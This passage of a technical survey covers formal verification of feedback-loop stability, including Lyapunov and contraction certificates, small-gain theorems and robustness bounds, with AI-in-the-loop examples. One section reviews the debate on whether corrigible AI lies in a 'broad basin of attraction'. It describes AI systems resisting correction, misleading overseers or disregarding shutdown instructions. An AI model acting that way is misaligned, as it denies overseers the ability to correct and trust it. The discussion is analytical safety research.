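The bound on the whole box is inconclusive, because it allows D to be −0.49 at x = 1, where the true value is 0.51. After the split, both halves pass. Lines fit the two squared terms more closely on a shorter interval, and the ReLU no longer needs a bound, since it is always off below 2 and always on above 2.

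Splitting never succeeds next to the target. On a box from 0 to a, the same calculation gives D ≥ 0.51ax − 0.25a², a bound that equals −0.25a² at x = 0. Halving the box cuts the shortfall to a quarter but never removes it, which is another reason to skip the zone around the target.

Alpha-beta-CROWN first searches for a counterexample, which would end the check. It then bounds the whole box, and splits the box only if the bound is inconclusive. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at the same time. The program can split a box along its longest side, but it usually works better to split the variable with the largest product of the bound's slope and the box's width along that variable. If time runs out while some boxes remain undecided, the result is inconclusive.

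### The condition for a discrete-time loop

The program accepts only boxes, whereas the set S that we want to certify, the states in a box B with V below a level ρ, usually has a curved edge. Requiring V to fall throughout B would be too strict, because the loop may diverge from the corners of B even when the certificate is valid on S. Li and colleagues therefore check that at every state x in B, at least one of the following holds:

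- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x is outside S and nothing is required of it.
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and the next state g(x) is in B.

The proof needs the clause about the next state because a loop that moves in steps can jump out of the box, where a trained V can take any value and has not been checked. Suppose the box runs from −3 to 3, and V is 4 at x = 2 but 0.5 at x = 7. A step from 2 to 7 would then count as a decrease, although the loop has left the only region that the proof covers. In the worked example, states between −3 and 3 lead to states between −2.6 and 2.6, so the clause holds.

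### The two-stage Zubov study

Li and colleagues, in their 2025 study of Zubov sampling, tested how far this kind of check extends as systems grow. Their training method aims for the largest possible region of attraction. It builds on a theorem by the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov about a function W whose values mark the exact edge of that region. One such function is

W(x) = tanh(a · C(x)),

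where a is a positive constant and C(x) is the distance from the target, raised to a fixed power and added up over the whole future path from x. If the path settles at the target fast enough, C is finite and W is below 1. If the path never settles, C is infinite and W is 1.

In the first stage of training, the network V learns to match W while the controller learns to make V fall. Simulating every path to its end would take too long, so the program simulates about 50 short time steps and uses V's value at the last state in place of the rest of the path.

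The choice of training states matters just as much. In the *cartpole* system, where a moving cart balances a pole, the final region filled less than 1% of the training box, so almost all random states would fall outside it. The program therefore draws one batch from inside the current estimate of the region and another from states where V is close to 1. It also starts with a small box and enlarges it to include the furthest states that converging paths visit. For a system with one position and one speed, the box grew from ±1 in both variables to ±27.6 and ±9.6. The second stage is ordinary counterexample-guided training.

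Because time is continuous in these systems, Li and colleagues check V's rate of change. They choose two levels c₁ < c₂ and require that rate to be negative wherever V lies between them. They also require the motion to point inwards wherever the region touches the side of the box. Every path that starts with V at most c₂ then reaches the zone where V is at most c₁ and stays there. In their examples with two or four variables, this zone filled less than 0.1% of the region. The proof does not cover how paths move within the zone.

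The rate of change of V is a sum of products between V's slopes and the speeds of the state variables, and linear functions bound products poorly. Li and colleagues therefore used three grades of checking, depending on what each system allowed:

- *Formal verification* proves the condition at every state between the two levels.
- *Counterexample search* runs the same kind of search as in training and passes if it finds no violation.
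- *Trajectory sampling* simulates paths from random states in the region and passes if they all converge. It does not check V at all.

The table compares the volumes of the regions, averaged over successful runs, with those from the best of three earlier methods. The last column gives how long formal verification took.

| System | State variables | Best earlier region | New region | Strongest check passed for the new region | Proof time (seconds) |
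|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 20.2 | 57.6 | Formal | 3.94 |
| Double integrator | 2 | 130.3 | 302.5 | Formal | 3.00 |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 487.5 | 2,946.5 | Formal | 3.64 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 306.3 | 1,169.2 | Formal | 3.94 |
| Path tracking, loose steering limit | 2 | 24.1 | 122.0 | Formal | 3.77 |
| Path tracking, tight steering limit | 2 | 14.9 | 73.8 | Formal | 3.67 |
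| Cartpole | 4 | 0.93 | 306.1 | Formal | 76,443 |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | 49.9 | 19,100 | Search | – |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 44.5 | 6.64 million | Search | 209,504, for a smaller claim |
| Ducted fan | 6 | – | 43,100 | Search | – |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | – | 1.17 billion | Sampling | – |

Volume ratios exaggerate gains in high dimensions. The new region for the 2D quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane, has about 150,000 times the volume of the best earlier one, which is equivalent to a factor of about 7 in each of the six state dimensions. The earlier methods also worked in discrete time and trained inside a fixed box, which limited the regions they could find.

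Verification time rises much faster than training time as systems become more complex. The two-variable systems took 15 to 51 minutes to train and about 4 seconds to verify. The cartpole took about two hours to train and 21 hours to verify. The solver dReal was between 30 and 10,000 times slower on the two-variable systems and returned no result for the cartpole.

For the 2D quadrotor, which has six variables, the program ran for 58 hours and proved only that the set with V at most 0.2 is forward-invariant, meaning that paths that start inside it stay there. This required checking only the thin shell where V is between 0.2 and 0.20001. The proof does not show that the paths reach the target. The proofs for multi-step certificates described earlier did cover convergence for a six-variable quadrotor, but they were in discrete time, where the condition contains no products with V's slopes.

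The experiments also show how much the checks differ in strictness. When Li and colleagues stopped after the first stage, every cartpole and 2D quadrotor controller passed trajectory sampling, but none passed the counterexample search. No controller passed any check when they replaced their method with ordinary random sampling or used counterexample training alone.

### What a million successful runs show

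For the 3D quadrotor, which has twelve state variables, Li and colleagues simulated over a million paths from the estimated region, and all of them converged. But longer searches found states where V did not decrease, so this V is not a valid certificate. The loop may still converge, and the evidence for that is the simulated paths.

Suppose a fraction p of the starting states lead to failure. The chance that a million independent random starts all succeed is (1 − p)^1,000,000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.000003, so if all million succeed, the failure rate is below about 3 in a million with 95% confidence.

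That limit applies to starting states drawn in the same way as those in the test. If a real drone meets some states more often than the test did, its failure rate may be higher. For example, a gust of wind or a person looking for a weakness may push it towards states where its controller fails.

In high dimensions, a set that fills a tiny share of the volume can also be wide. In twelve dimensions, a cube about 35% as wide as the region in each dimension fills only about 3 millionths of its volume. A million starts drawn uniformly at random would have a 5% chance of missing a set of failures that large. No number of successful runs would rule out a worst case much worse than the average.

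Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, try to estimate the worst case from samples. Their program starts at random states and moves, with some added noise, towards states where V's rate of change is highest. It divides the results into blocks, keeps the highest value from each, and fits a probability distribution to these maxima. If the distribution's estimated upper limit, plus a margin for sampling error, is below zero, the region passes. They applied the method to a system with 500 state variables at a nominal confidence of 99.99%.

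That confidence holds only if the samples follow the distribution that the theory assumes, and Zanotta and colleagues point out that a finite number of runs generally cannot establish this. They call the result a conditional certificate. The extrapolation is also very long in 500 dimensions. The curve has a location μ, a scale σ and a shape ξ, and its upper end is μ − σ/ξ. For an ordinary smooth peak, their theorem gives ξ = −2/500 = −0.004, which puts the upper end 250σ above μ. If the fit gave −0.005 instead, the estimate would drop by 50σ, so a small error in the fitted shape can decide whether the region passes.

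### Attempts to prove more

One way to reduce the computation is to prove a weaker claim. Akinwande and colleagues built CLIPPER, which checks whether a loop reaches a goal and avoids unsafe states within a fixed number of steps. It doesn't cover later behavior, so it can't show stability. CLIPPER writes the steps of the loop as one expression and bounds each later state by a linear function of the starting state. When the bounds are too loose, it can split the starting box, a unit in the controller, or the range of an intermediate state. In two test problems, splitting intermediate states gave final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting box into the same number of pieces.

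The required property was true in eight of the 12 benchmark problems, and CLIPPER proved it in six of them. The largest of these six had six state variables. One of that size, a cruise-control problem, took CLIPPER 0.5 seconds, compared with 12 and 111 seconds for the two mixed-integer tools. A navigation problem with only four variables took it 865 seconds, so the running time does not depend only on the number of variables. Akinwande and colleagues suggest that CLIPPER did poorly there because the set of possible states rotates as the vehicle turns, while the boxes CLIPPER encloses it in do not.

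CLIPPER computed guaranteed bounds on the states of a simulated twelve-variable aeroplane over 20 steps in 14.6 seconds, although the property specified in the benchmark is false for this aeroplane. This calculation is feasible because it only has to follow the states reachable from one small starting box for a short time, whereas a region-of-attraction proof has to cover every state in the region. On a twelve-variable quadrotor over 50 steps, neither CLIPPER nor any of the other tools that support the problem produced a conclusive result. All these results are for discrete-time approximations of the benchmark systems.

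Cao and colleagues look for an algebraic proof and avoid boxes where they can. In their system, LLM2Cert, a language model proposes a formula for a Lyapunov or barrier function and, where needed, for the controller. The program derives the conditions the formulas must meet and sends most of them to satisfiability solvers. Those the solvers can't settle go to Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The language model writes the Lean proof and revises it when Lean reports an error. It can't change the statement to be proved, so a mistake by the model wastes time without producing a false certificate.

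In one example with two state variables, the loop starts near the origin and must never enter a disc around the point (2, 2). The model proposed the barrier function 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is zero on a circle of radius 1 that separates the starting region from the disc. No path can cross the circle outwards if the barrier function increases along the path at every point of the circle. This condition contains a cosine and sets no limits on the variables, and the only solver that could accept it timed out. The model's third attempt at a Lean proof succeeded, showing that the rate of increase is at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle.

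LLM2Cert found and verified certificates for 81 of 105 benchmark problems, including 8 of 14 newly built high-dimensional ones. Of those 81 certificates, solvers alone could verify all 41 that involved only polynomials but just 18 of the other 40. Cao and colleagues tested five earlier methods on the 51 problems that at least one of them supported. These methods certified 19 under their own conditions, which sometimes allowed a tolerance or a skipped zone, and only 11 of those certificates passed the exact conditions. LLM2Cert verified 40 of the 51 without skipping a zone. But its controllers are short formulas that a language model proposes, so these results don't show that it can verify a trained neural network.

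Algebra can avoid the growth in computation because a single identity may cover all states. For a linear loop, solving one matrix equation gives a quadratic V, even with hundreds of state variables. Zanotta and colleagues list other kinds of structure that make large systems easier to check. Some methods exploit sparsity, where each variable affects only a few others. Others give each part of a connected system its own Lyapunov function. If a twelve-variable system consists of six loosely connected pairs, a grid with 20 points per variable needs 6 × 400 = 2,400 points instead of 4 quadrillion, but the proof must also show that the connections are weak enough. A third approach limits the steepness of the networks during training so that samples can prove the condition, but the number of samples still grows rapidly with dimension. Zanotta and colleagues say deterministic methods are usually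 limited to about 20 dimensions, and they consider sound proofs currently infeasible for large nonlinear systems in which every variable affects many others.

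## Proving convergence when the end state is unknown

The certificates described so far measure progress towards a known target. When a person drafts a contract with a language model, nobody knows the final text in advance, so there is no target x* at which to set V to zero. Several older methods from control theory can prove that a loop settles without specifying where.

### Contraction

*Contraction* compares two paths of the loop with each other. Take the earlier controller with a constant error, which gave x(t+1) = 0.7x(t) + 0.3, and suppose the engineer knows the factor 0.7 but not the error c. While the motor stays within its limits, two paths x and y satisfy

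x(t+1) − y(t+1) = 0.7(x(t) − y(t)).

The unknown c cancels. The gap shrinks by 30% at each step, so all paths end up together, at c/0.3.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, give the general definition. A loop x(t+1) = g(x(t)) is contracting on a forward-invariant set if there is a distance d and a number ρ below 1 such that, for every pair of states in the set,

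d(g(x), g(y)) ≤ ρ · d(x, y).

This is enough to prove that an equilibrium exists. Let D be the distance covered by the first step from a starting state. The second step covers at most ρD, the third at most ρ²D, and so on, so the whole path is at most D/(1 − ρ) long. The path therefore approaches a state, which lies in the set if the set includes its edge. Since g is continuous, this state is an equilibrium. There can't be a second equilibrium, because a step brings any two different states closer together and equilibria don't move. *Higher-Order Nonlinear Contraction Analysis* identifies this result, the contraction mapping theorem, as a special case of contraction analysis.

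The argument also limits how far the unknown end state can be from the start. If the first step covers a distance of 0.3 and ρ is 0.7, the end state is within 1 of the start. The state can be anything for which a suitable distance can be defined, including the weights of a model that people repeatedly retrain.

If the rule changes over time, for example because a robot follows a timetable, there may be no equilibrium. *Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Dissipation Potential* (2026) gives the corresponding continuous-time result that all paths in a forward-invariant contraction region converge to each other exponentially. If the planned path lies in that region, all the other paths there therefore converge to it.

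### A distance that varies over the state space

In the worked example with the limited motor, every path that starts between −5 and 5 converges to 0, but the ordinary distance between two paths does not always shrink. Paths that start at 3 and 4 move to 2.6 and 3.8 after one step, so the distance between them grows from 1 to 1.2.

We can fix this by giving more weight to gaps near the edge. A tiny gap at x counts as m(x) times its length, where m(x) = 25/(5 − |x|)². For x above 2, a step multiplies both the gap and the distance from 5 by 1.2. The larger distance divides m by 1.44, so the weighted gap is multiplied by 1.2/1.44, or about 0.83. For x between −2 and 2, a step multiplies the gap by 0.7 and the weight falls as well. Every weighted gap therefore shrinks by at least 16% per step. For example, the weighted distance between 3 and 4 is 12.5, and one step reduces it to 10.4.

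With several state variables, a matrix M(x) supplies the weights. A small displacement δ at state x has length √(δᵀM(x)δ), and one step turns δ into Δ = g(x + δ) − g(x). The condition is

√(ΔᵀM(g(x))Δ) ≤ ρ√(δᵀM(x)δ).

Li and colleagues prove that checking small displacements is enough if the set is connected. The distance between two faraway states is the length of the shortest route between them within the set. One step of the loop shrinks each tiny piece of that route, so it shrinks the whole route.

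A Lyapunov function can take any form, which makes the search for one open-ended. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) points out that a contraction proof always uses a quadratic function of the displacement, which leaves only the matrix M to find. If all paths converge exponentially to one another, a suitable M exists.

Li and colleagues set M(x) = μI + R(x)ᵀR(x), where R is a trained neural network, I is the identity matrix and μ is a small positive number. This form guarantees that every displacement has a positive length. Training follows the counterexample loop, except that a counterexample is now a pair of nearby states whose gap fails to shrink. The program starts with a small region and enlarges it in ten stages, and alpha-beta-CROWN then checks the result. Their condition doesn't require derivatives of the loop's rule, so it allows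 controllers built from ReLU units. The table shows how much of each system's verified region of attraction they could prove contracting with a trained M(x) and with a single fixed matrix.

| System (two state variables each) | Trained M(x) | Fixed matrix | Proof time, trained M(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 100% | 33.7% | 109 seconds |
| Polynomial system | 92.8% | 13.8% | 290 seconds |
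| Two-machine power system | 100% | 31.3% | 62 seconds |
| Pendulum with a neural controller | 88.6% | none | 5.8 hours |

Only the pendulum had a learned controller. The verifier must check pairs of states, which doubles the number of variables, so larger systems will be even harder to verify.

These experiments also relied on a known end state, because Li and colleagues derived the forward-invariant set from a Lyapunov function centred on a known equilibrium. Some loops have such a set by construction. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) studies a loop in which a language model reads a fixed prompt followed by one vector. The model outputs probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one), and the average of the tokens' vectors, weighted by these probabilities, becomes the next input. Because each new input is an average of the tokens' vectors,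 the loop can't leave the region those vectors enclose. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one equilibrium, but it doesn't show that any path converges to it.

### Small gain

Proving that a whole loop contracts requires a model of the whole loop. It would be easier to study the assistant and the user separately and combine the results. *Nonlinear Contraction Tools for Constrained Optimization* (2012) notes that many ways of combining contracting systems preserve contraction, but feedback can destroy it. Suppose x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.8y(t) and y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + 0.8x(t). Each part contracts when the other is held fixed, but from x = y = 1, both values grow by 30% per step.

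The *gain* of a part of a feedback loop is the largest factor by which that part can amplify a change in its input. The *small-gain theorem* guarantees that the loop is stable if the product of the gains around it is below 1.

Suppose we score each message in a conversation from 0 to 10 by how alarmed it sounds. The assistant has a gain of 0.8, so if the user's message had sounded 1 point more alarmed, the reply's score would differ by at most 0.8. The user has a gain of 1.1 and so overreacts slightly to replies. One round multiplies any difference by at most 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88, so at most 28% of the original difference is left after ten rounds and at most 8% after twenty. If each message depends only on the one before, this shows that the conversation converges to a single level of alarm, without our having to know that level.

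With a user gain of 1.3, the product of the two gains is 1.04. If each party scales every change by its full gain, a small difference grows by 4% per round and doubles in 18 rounds.

Doll and Shames (2026), in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, prove a general version that also allows for memory and outside disturbances. The idea is to bound each part's total change by the other's. Let a and b be the total changes in the user's and the assistant's messages over the conversation so far, and let p and q be the outside disturbances to each. Then

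a ≤ 1.1b + p and b ≤ 0.8a + q.

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives 0.12a ≤ p + 1.1q, so a ≤ 8.3p + 9.2q. The total change is bounded, although it can be more than eight times the disturbance. With a user gain of 1.3, the same substitution gives −0.04a ≤ p + 1.3q, which is true for any a and so does not bound it.

The loop can therefore be stable even when the product of the gains is above 1. Suppose the assistant passes on 0.8 of any change in tone and 0.1 of any change in factual content, while the user passes on 0.1 of a change in tone and 1.3 of a change in content. The gains are again 0.8 and 1.3, but after one round a change in tone shrinks to 8% of its original size and a change in content to 13%.

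The theorem's conclusion also depends on which quantity the gains apply to. Doll and Shames apply them to the size of the signals, which proves that the signals stay bounded. Proving that two conversations converge requires gains that apply to the difference between them. *On an Abstraction of Lyapunov and Lagrange Stability* (2025) proves a single small-gain theorem that covers both Lyapunov stability and boundedness.

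For people and language models, the hard part is finding the gains. A gain is a worst case over all inputs, so an average measured in a user study is not enough. Even a small change in input, such as inserting the word "not", may reverse a reply. In the example, the assistant's gain of 0.8 leaves room for a user gain of up to 1.25, so underestimating the user's gain by 14% would invalidate the proof. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves stability theorems for AI agents in feedback loops, but acknowledges that the bounds such theorems assume may be hard to verify for large language models.

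### When V only fails to rise

Doll and Shames prove that a function V can still show stability if it never rises but does not fall at every step. Let K be the set of states where V is zero. If V is continuous and positive outside K, and the states below some level of V form a closed and bounded set, then paths that start close to K stay close to it, though they may never reach it. K can contain many states, and the loop's rule need not be continuous.

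*LaSalle's invariance principle* can often show where the paths go. Suppose a path stays in a closed and bounded set, V never rises, and both V and the loop's rule are continuous. The path then approaches a set of states from which the loop can continue forever without changing V. This is because V approaches a limit c along the path, so V equals c at any state that the path keeps returning arbitrarily close to. If the loop starts from such a state, every later state is also of this kind, so V stays at c.

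A pendulum with friction illustrates the principle. It loses energy except at the instants when it stops at the end of a swing. It can remain motionless only when it hangs straight down or balances exactly upright, so every path approaches one of these two equilibria, though the principle does not determine which.

The same reasoning helps with tools. Suppose a coding agent keeps an edit only if the number of failing tests does not rise, and let V be that number. Since V is a whole number that never rises, it can fall only finitely many times and must eventually stay constant. But it may stay at three while the agent swaps one faulty version for another forever. To prove that the agent fixes the program, we would have to show that V can't stay at three forever, or at any other number above zero.

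### Loops with several attractors

A loop with two separate attractors cannot be contracting over its whole state space, because paths that start in different attractors stay apart forever, whereas contraction would bring them together. A single cycle also rules out contraction if the loop's rule doesn't change over time, because two paths that follow the cycle one step apart never converge.

The conversation with a user gain of 1.3 can have two attractors, because the scale of alarm ends at 0 and 10. Suppose the level m follows

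m(t+1) = 5 + 1.04(m(t) − 5), clipped to the range from 0 to 10.

A conversation that starts at exactly 5 stays there, while one that starts at 5.1 reaches 10 and one that starts at 4.9 reaches 0. The value 5 is the *basin boundary*, which separates starts that lead to one attractor from starts that lead to the other. Near the boundary, a push of 0.2 changes the final outcome by 10. The effect is slow to appear, since the conversation that starts at 5.1 has reached only 5.7 after 50 rounds and takes 100 rounds to reach 10. After that, only a push of more than 5 would send it to 0.

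Jones proved that the loop that feeds a language model its averaged output can have several attractors. With a fixed vector added to the internal state of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, the loop has an attracting cycle of two states and another of three at the same settings. The proof uses interval arithmetic, which gives guaranteed bounds on every rounding error. Ordinary text generation is a different system because its context grows, but experiments have found attractors there too.

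When a loop has several possible end states, a proof can cover one basin of attraction at a time by showing contraction within a forward-invariant set inside that basin. If the loop settles into a cycle of three states, the engineer can treat three steps as one, which makes each of those states an equilibrium. The guarantee depends on knowing which basin the loop starts in and how far disturbances can push its state.

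### Does an AI that accepts correction lie in a broad basin?

The idea of a basin also appears in a debate about future AI systems. Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it lets the people responsible for it correct it or shut it down and does not try to manipulate them. In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that corrigible systems lie in a "broad basin of attraction".

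Christiano considers an AI that has learned a slightly distorted version of its overseer's preferences. An ordinary AI would build successors that share its own preferences, so the distortion would persist or grow. A corrigible AI would want its successors to share the overseer's preferences. It may know those only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would want the errors fixed, so it helps to fix them. Developers would then only have to come close enough to the target for later versions to move towards it. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, a later essay, presents this as Christiano's reason for thinking corrigible AI safer than AI that has to learn human values in full. Max Harms, another researcher, similarly argues that an almost-corrigible AI does not protect itself, so it will help people who want to make it more corrigible.

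The essay *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* objects that this process corrects only the errors that somebody can detect. It compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake. They can fix every leak they find, but the ship may still break up in an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Similarly, an AI that passes its developers' tests may fail after it has run large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own goals. The AI can't easily warn its developers, because it too is guessing how it will change. Retraining may also remove the visible symptom of a flaw without fixing the cause.

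In the discussion below the essay, one reader suggested that the AI might notice such changes as they happened and report them. The author agreed this could work for gradual changes, but expected many to be too fast or too messy to catch. Another reader argued that an AI that reasons well about evidence always stays correctable. Even if it were almost certain it knew what people wanted, a reaction from them that it had given one-in-a-billion odds should make it look for an explanation it had missed. The author replied that such an AI would eventually stop deferring, because it would think people had nothing left to teach it.

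A feedback loop that learns from evidence can also converge to the wrong equilibrium. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines AI systems that infer a person's goals from their behaviour. If the programmers give the system a set of possible goals that leaves out the true one, its beliefs do not converge to the truth, and it may disregard instructions to shut down.

An AI can also drift in a great many directions, and a basin of attraction has to pull it back whichever way it drifts. This may be less of a problem if training and self-modification move a system in only a few of these directions, but someone would have to show that none of those few is dangerous.

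Christiano's argument is informal. For it to become a theorem, someone would have to define at least the following:

- **The state.** This has to determine what the next version of the AI will be like. It therefore includes the AI's weights and memory, the developers' tests and training methods, and the beliefs of the overseers, which the AI can influence.
- **The update rule.** One step would be a round of testing, reporting, retraining and use, including any changes that the AI makes to itself. The rule changes as the AI becomes more capable, so the proof has to hold for every rule in the sequence.
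- **The decreasing quantity.** One candidate for V is the highest probability, over all situations the AI could meet, that it resists a correction or misleads its overseers about one.

The theorem would then need an inequality such as V(next version) ≤ ρV(current version) + w, where ρ is below 1 and w limits the new errors in each round. With ρ = 0.8 and w = 0.02, the upper bound on V would approach 0.1 from any start where the inequality kept holding, and those starts would form the basin. With ρ = 1, V could rise by 0.02 in every round. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for agents with no mechanism for correction, whose values can drift even if the error at each step is bounded.

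Developers can't measure this V. They can measure only how often the AI resists correction in their own tests, and retraining can reduce that rate to zero. This resembles the situation in LaSalle's principle, since the rate can't fall further and the process has reached the set of AIs that pass every test. That set includes corrigible AIs and ones that would resist correction elsewhere. The broad-basin claim requires some further force that separates them, such as honest reports from the AI itself.

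There is little evidence on the size of ρ. *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated language models' preferences and how much the models disliked futures in which those preferences had been reversed. Larger models were more opposed to these changes, but the study does not show that models act to prevent them. It also compares separate models, while ρ describes how one version of a model shapes the next.

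Existing theorems about corrigibility do not prove convergence. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) converts almost any goal into one that gives an AI no reason to block updates. The AI chooses actions by the reward it predicts it would get if it could prevent updates without losing any reward, so actually preventing them gains it nothing. The guarantee assumes the AI has the converted goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) allows for imperfect learning and bounds the probability of a safety violation, even for agents that create copies of themselves. But the bound takes the learning error as given, while a basin theorem would have to show that the error shrinks from one version to the next.

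## When the model of the world is wrong or incomplete

A certificate proves a property of a set of equations, which never match the real system exactly. The worked example with the limited motor shows how serious the effects of a mismatch can be.

In the model, the loop is x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), with u = −0.5x clipped to the range from −1 to 1, and it converges to 0 from every start between −5 and 5. Suppose the true growth factor is 1.4. Near 0, each step multiplies the state by 0.9 instead of 0.7, so the loop still converges there. But when u is at its upper or lower limit, the growth is harder to counter. For positive x, the rule becomes x(t+1) = 1.4x(t) − 1, whose equilibrium is at 2.5 instead of 5. In the model, a loop that starts at 4 moves to 3.80 and eventually returns to 0. The real loop moves to 4.60, then to 5.44, and keeps growing. If the true factor is 1.6, the loop diverges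 from every start except 0.

Even when the factor is right, something outside the model can push the state, as wind pushes a drone. Suppose each step adds a disturbance w(t) of size at most 0.3. In the worst case, the motor removes 1 and the disturbance adds 0.3, so x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 0.7, and the edge of the region moves from 5 to 3.5. A loop that starts between 3.5 and 5 may still recover, but only if the disturbances are mild.

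| True growth factor | Largest disturbance | Starts with a guarantee | Where the loop settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | between −5 and 5 | at 0 |
| 1.4 | 0 | between −2.5 and 2.5 | at 0 |
| 1.6 | 0 | only 0 | – |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | between −3.5 and 3.5 | within 1 of 0 |
| 1.4 | 0.3 | none | – |

The last row combines two errors that the controller can handle separately, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the failure. Near the target, the worst case is x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.3, which would settle at 3, but the motor reaches its limit at 2. A constant push of 0.3 moves the state from 0 past 2 in eleven steps, and the state then grows without bound.

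An engineer can still prove stability without knowing the factor exactly. If the factor is known to lie between 1.1 and 1.3, the verifier can treat it as an extra variable and check that V = x² falls for every combination of state and factor. The highest factor is the worst case, and it gives a region between about −3.33 and 3.33. Since V falls whichever factor applies, the proof holds even if the factor changes at every step. Each unknown number adds a dimension to the search.

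### Bounded disturbances

With a disturbance that never stops, the loop can't converge to the target, so the engineer needs a weaker claim. *Input-to-state stability* means that bounded disturbances cause only a bounded deviation, which fades when they stop. Formally, the size of x(t) has to be at most

β(size of x(0), t) + γ(largest disturbance so far),

where β shrinks to zero as t grows, and γ is zero for zero disturbance and increases with the disturbance. In the example, with starts between −2 and 2 and disturbances no larger than d, the size of x(t) is at most 0.7^t times the size of x(0), plus d/0.3. The second term comes from adding up the effects of old disturbances, which shrink by 30% per step: d(1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + …) = d/0.3.

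A Lyapunov function can prove this without following any path. The condition that V falls by a fixed fraction becomes

V(x(t+1)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x(t)) + d,

where d is now the most that a disturbance can add to V in one step. Applying the inequality repeatedly shows that V(x(t)) is at most (1 − κ)^t V(x(0)) + d/κ. The first part vanishes, so V settles below d/κ. With V equal to the absolute value of x, κ = 0.3 and d = 0.3, the limit is 1, as in the table.

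The same inequality gives a *robustly forward-invariant* set, which is a set that no sequence of allowed disturbances can take the loop out of. If V is at most c now, it is at most (1 − κ)c + d after one step, which is no more than c as long as c is at least d/κ. So the set where V is at most c is robustly forward-invariant for any such c, provided that the condition holds throughout the set. This puts a lower limit on c, because disturbances would push the loop out of a smaller set, and an upper limit, because the set can't extend beyond the region that the verifier checked. In the example, with disturbances of up to 0.3, every interval from −c to c with c between 1 and 3.5 is robustly forward-invariant. At a disturbance of 0.6 the lower and upper limits on c meet at 2, and above 0.6 no such interval exists.

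If only states within 0.9 of the target are acceptable, nobody can prove this loop safe against disturbances of 0.3, however long it has run without trouble, because some series of those disturbances would push the state more than 0.9 from the target.

The division by κ also shows why it is useful to know how fast V decreases. If V falls by only 1% per step, a disturbance that adds 0.01 to V at each step can keep V at 1. Without a rate, a proof that V falls can't be used to calculate how large a disturbance the loop can withstand.

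### Random disturbances

A worst-case bound can be too strict or may not exist. Suppose the growth factor in the example is 0.7 or 1.7 with equal probability at each step. The state near the target is then multiplied by 0.2 or 1.2. If the larger factor came up every time, the loop would diverge from every starting state except 0, so a worst-case proof of stability is impossible. But near the target, V = x² is multiplied by 0.04 or 1.44 with equal probability, so it falls by an average of 26% per step.

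A *supermartingale* is a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. If V is a supermartingale and is never negative, the chance that it ever reaches a level c is at most V(start)/c. To see why, suppose we stop each path when V first reaches c. The average of V over all paths can't rise above V(start). If a fraction p of the paths stop at c or higher, they contribute at least pc to that average, so pc is at most V(start).

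With V = x², a loop that starts at 0.2 has at most a 0.04/4, or 1%, chance of ever reaching 2, where the motor hits its limit. Using |x|³ as V, which also falls on average, lowers the bound to 0.1%. The true chance is about 0.01%, since the state has to grow on thirteen steps in a row or climb back from a much lower value.

The bound depends on the assumed probabilities. If the factor 1.7 came up 70% of the time instead of 50%, V = x² would rise by 2% per step on average, and the proof would fail. Long gusts have a similar effect because they make one high factor more likely to follow another.

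*Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* applies the same bound in continuous time to find starts from which a system converges with at least a given probability. The researchers trained a network W with three hidden layers of ten units, using a version of Zubov's equation for random systems. The network did not meet the conditions close to the equilibrium, so they combined it with a quadratic function V that did. A path first has to get into the set where V is at most c₁ before W reaches its outer level β, and then has to converge before V reaches a higher level c₂. The probability of both is at least

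(1 − W(start)/β) · (1 − c₁/c₂).

If the two fractions are 0.2 and 0.1, for example, the loop converges with a probability of at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

They tested the method on one oscillator with two state variables and no controller. The solver dReal verified a larger region with the network than with a quadratic function alone or with sum-of-squares programming. More than 10% of 10,000 simulated paths converged from one starting point outside the noise-free oscillator's region of attraction, so noise can sometimes help the system converge.

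The theorem requires the noise to vanish at the equilibrium, so it does not cover a drone hovering in gusty air. Noise that persists at the target makes V rise there on average. If the noise is also unbounded, as in the usual bell-curve model, the loop in the worked example will eventually leave any bounded region, because every step has a small chance of a large enough push. A guarantee can then cover only a limited time. If V rises by at most b per step on average, the chance of V reaching c within T steps is at most (V(start) + bT)/c. With b = 0.01 and c = 4, a loop that starts at the target has at most a 25% chance of reaching V = 4 within 100 steps. At 400 steps, the bound reaches 100% and gives no information.

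### Learned models of the system

When nobody has equations for a system, engineers can train a network to predict its next state. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN can check a feedback loop whose environment is such a network, as Li and colleagues note in their tutorial on it. The proof applies to the real system only if somebody bounds the difference between the network's predictions and the system's behavior.

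Suppose the predicted next state is never off by more than e anywhere in the region, and V changes by at most L per unit of distance. V at the real next state is then at most Le higher than at the predicted one, so

V(real next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + Le.

This is the condition for a bounded disturbance, with Le in place of d. V settles below Le/κ, as long as that level lies inside the checked region and the real next state always stays in the area where the bounds hold. With κ = 0.3, L = 1 and an error e of up to 0.05, the loop in the example ends within 0.17 of the target.

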